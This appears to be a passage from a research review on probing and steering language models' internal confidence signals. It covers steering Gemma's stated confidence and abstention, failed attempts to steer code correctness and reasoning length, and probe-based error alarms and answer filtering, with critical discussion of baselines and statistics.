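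The earlier paper also tested steering with a direction, the difference between the newline's average activation over 25 high-confidence cases and its average over 25 low-confidence ones, all with correct answers. Averaging over many questions removes most of what is specific to any one answer. Adding the direction raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. The same procedure had no effect at the next token or at the colon just before the answer.

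The paper reports that these edits stayed within the natural range of activations. Its figures support this for the weaker push but not entirely for the stronger one. After the stronger push, the newline's activation had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the original, whereas 90% of natural pairs lie between 0.998 and 1.000. However, general disruption is an unlikely explanation, because the same push at the next token moved the activation there about as far without changing the stated confidence.

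In a third test, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens across 12 neighbouring layers. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, stopping the last token from reading the newline changed about 21% of ratings. Stopping it from reading the question and answer directly changed about 10%, no more than a control that blocked the next token. So the last token gets some of its information from the newline, but most ratings stayed the same without that link. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the link had no effect, possibly because the information reached the last token through some of the hundred or so tokens in between.

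These results concern Gemma's stated confidence, while the later paper concerns whether Gemma endorses its answer. The two are related, since the verdict probe's score has a correlation of 0.60 with stated confidence, but stated confidence depends more on the newline. Ablating the newline partly disrupted Gemma's confidence ratings but had little effect on d′ or the margin between Y and N. Repeating the swap with the verdict as the outcome would be the most direct way to connect the two papers.

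### Steering a choice and steering a solution

Steering can also change what a model does as well as what it reports. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. They steered the model at the last prompt token on 500 of these questions. Steering towards high confidence made Gemma abstain less often, and steering towards low confidence had the opposite effect.

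However, the researchers built the steering direction by contrasting cases in which Gemma's probability for its best answer far exceeded its probability for abstaining with cases in which the two were close. Adding that direction just before the model chooses may simply favour the four answers over abstaining. A mediation analysis found that steering worked mainly by shifting probability between abstaining and answering. But Gemma always chose its most probable option here, so steering could not have changed a choice without shifting those probabilities. A direction built from questions without an abstain option would better test whether confidence drives the choice.

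Attempts to make a model produce better answers have been less successful. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed six code-writing diffusion models in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* and reported steering results for one of them, DiffuCoder-7B. They took the difference between the mean activations of passing and failing programs and used it both as a probe and as a steering direction. On 19 programming problems, the probe ranked passing attempts above failing attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for the model's own confidence.

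In the main steering experiment, the share of programs that passed their tests was as follows:

| Steering | Share passing |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions, average of ten | 42.9% |
| Towards passing programs | 38.8% |
| Towards failing programs | 29.8% |

In a second experiment with 30 tasks, DiffuCoder solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards passing programs and 5 when steered towards failing ones. It solved 15 when steered towards passing programs only at positions it had not yet filled in. It solved 16 when steered in a random direction at those positions, so a difference of one task is little evidence of an effect.

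The large loss from the negative push shows that the direction has some effect on the output, but not that the model uses it as a measure of correctness. The number of programs that compiled fell from 26 to 16, and the number that passed fell by the same amount, so the push may have damaged the syntax more than the logic. The push was also strong, at 40% of the activation's average length, compared with 6% and 15% in the verbal-confidence experiments. In a separate test, random noise reduced the probe's AUROC while the share of passing programs stayed comparatively stable, which suggests that writing working code did not depend much on the information the probe used.

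Miglani and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong signal is too general to repair a program. One program may need `<=` in place of `<`, while another needs a different algorithm, and steering both in the same direction can't make both corrections. This may also help explain why Kirin's seven ways of choosing a steering direction in Ouro-RLTT did not consistently improve the model's answers. A confidence rating or a decision to abstain is easier to steer because changing it requires only a shift along one scale.

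That explanation is incomplete, because the length of a model's reasoning is also a single quantity, and one attempt to steer it failed. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), linear probes predicted how many tokens the model Qwen3.5-4B would write while solving olympiad problems, with a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 between predicted and actual lengths. The researchers then tried to steer the length on 60 problems by pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction at layer 15.

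In a preregistered test, Ishraq and colleagues edited the model's activations and found that the probe's reading at later layers moved by about 0.19 on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms, an upward shift of that size predicts about 21% more tokens, but the length of the reasoning did not change. This null result is more informative than most because the shift at later layers shows that the edit had not simply disappeared. However, they tried only one layer, one direction and one strength, and the probe draws on some 20 to 50 dimensions. They note that a direction for reasoning length from earlier work did change how long a model reasoned.

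### Using the probe as an alarm

A researcher can also leave the activations alone and act on the probe's score from outside. Goel and colleagues did this with the probes that detected inserted arithmetic errors almost perfectly. Whenever the score at a step passed a cut-off, they applied one of three responses, at most three times per problem:

- Reprompting added an instruction to recheck the work.
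- Replacing the prior step made the model redo the step before the alarm and continue from the new result.
- Branch-and-pick sampled four versions of the current step and kept the one with the lowest error score.

They counted an answer as rescued if it went from wrong to right, and as broken if it went from right to wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, branch-and-pick rescued four answers and broke none. If each changed answer were equally likely to be rescued or broken, four changes would all be rescues one time in 16, so this is weak evidence that the method is safe. The results for Qwen2.5-3B cover 65 problems:

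| Response | Rescued | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing the prior step | 21 | 16 | +5 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 | +3 |

Goel and colleagues favour branch-and-pick because it broke few answers, but replacing the prior step had the larger net gain on this model. The effect of replacement depended on the type of error. It rescued seven answers and broke one when the unit was wrong, but rescued two and broke four when the percentage was wrong. With only 9 to 16 problems per error type, these differences are only suggestive.

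The results don't show how much the probe contributed. Branch-and-pick gives the model four new attempts at a step, and even choosing among them at random might correct some answers. Goel and colleagues don't report a comparison with random choice. They estimate that the method increases computation about tenfold, so it should also be compared with other uses of the same amount of computation, such as sampling ten complete answers and taking the most common one.

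Replacing the prior step reduced the share of problems that set off the alarm from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not rise to match. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction their probe reads is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. The evidence is weak because there was little accuracy to gain. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems when no error was inserted, and the inserted errors reduced this by 4 to 8 percentage points. Goel and colleagues also edited the text rather than changing the activations directly, and they acknowledge that a causal claim would require interventions such as patching.

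### Deciding when to abstain

A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. For example, a program could withhold every answer with a low probe score. For this purpose the score only has to predict mistakes, so even a probe that just detects hard questions could help.

Kirin tested this use on 614 logic answers from Ouro-RLTT. The probe read the reasoning up to the final answer line. When the program kept the 70% of answers with the highest probe scores, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when it ranked them by surface features such as length and token log-probability. That is about 32 mistakes instead of 50 among the 430 accepted answers. The advantage held at most levels of coverage (the share of answers the program accepts), but at 95% it was too small to distinguish from chance.

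The texts often stated the conclusion before the final answer line. This undermined Kirin's test of forecasting, but it isn't a problem here because the program decides only after the model has written its reasoning.

Whether to withhold an answer also depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L and abstaining is worth 0, answering pays when the probability p of being right satisfies

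p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses four, the cut-off is 0.8. With this scoring, answering the 70% of questions ranked highest by Kirin's probe earns about 44 points per 100 questions, compared with about 29 for the surface features. If mistakes carry no penalty, the best policy is to answer everything, and neither ranking helps. Applying the cut-off also requires calibrated probabilities.

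The fairest baseline for a probe depends on when the decision has to be made and what other information is available by then. Before the model has finished answering, the alternatives are features of the question and the log-probabilities of the tokens so far. The main attraction of a probe at this stage is that stopping an attempt that will fail saves computation. Once the answer exists, its length, average log-probability and logit margin are alternatives that take little computation.

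If the system has enough compute to generate several complete answers, the probe should be compared with a baseline that includes agreement among them. Adding Kirin's early probe to that baseline produced no measurable improvement. The probe did carry some separate information, since it still distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69 among answers with which all the other samples agreed. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so there were few mistakes left to catch.

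Kirin also used a probe to choose one of four generated responses. On 39 questions with both right and wrong options, the probe chose a right answer 34 times, against 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only features such as the responses' length and whether they contained a final answer line was right 35 times. Most of the sets of four included an unfinished response, and avoiding it was often enough to get a right answer. When every response had a readable answer, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector on 24, a difference too small to be conclusive.

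A linear probe takes very little compute to run, since it needs only one weighted sum per activation. Getting access to the activations and a set of labelled answers from the same model, ideally on the same task, takes more effort. The program also withholds some right answers, so results should report coverage alongside accuracy.

Another baseline is to let the model abstain. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, models abstained more often when their confidence was low, so filtering answers with a probe that tracks this confidence may withhold many of the same ones. But abstention rates vary greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, even though the prompt strongly encouraged avoiding errors. For such a model, an external score with an adjustable cut-off could be more useful, if it ranks the model's wrong answers below its right ones.
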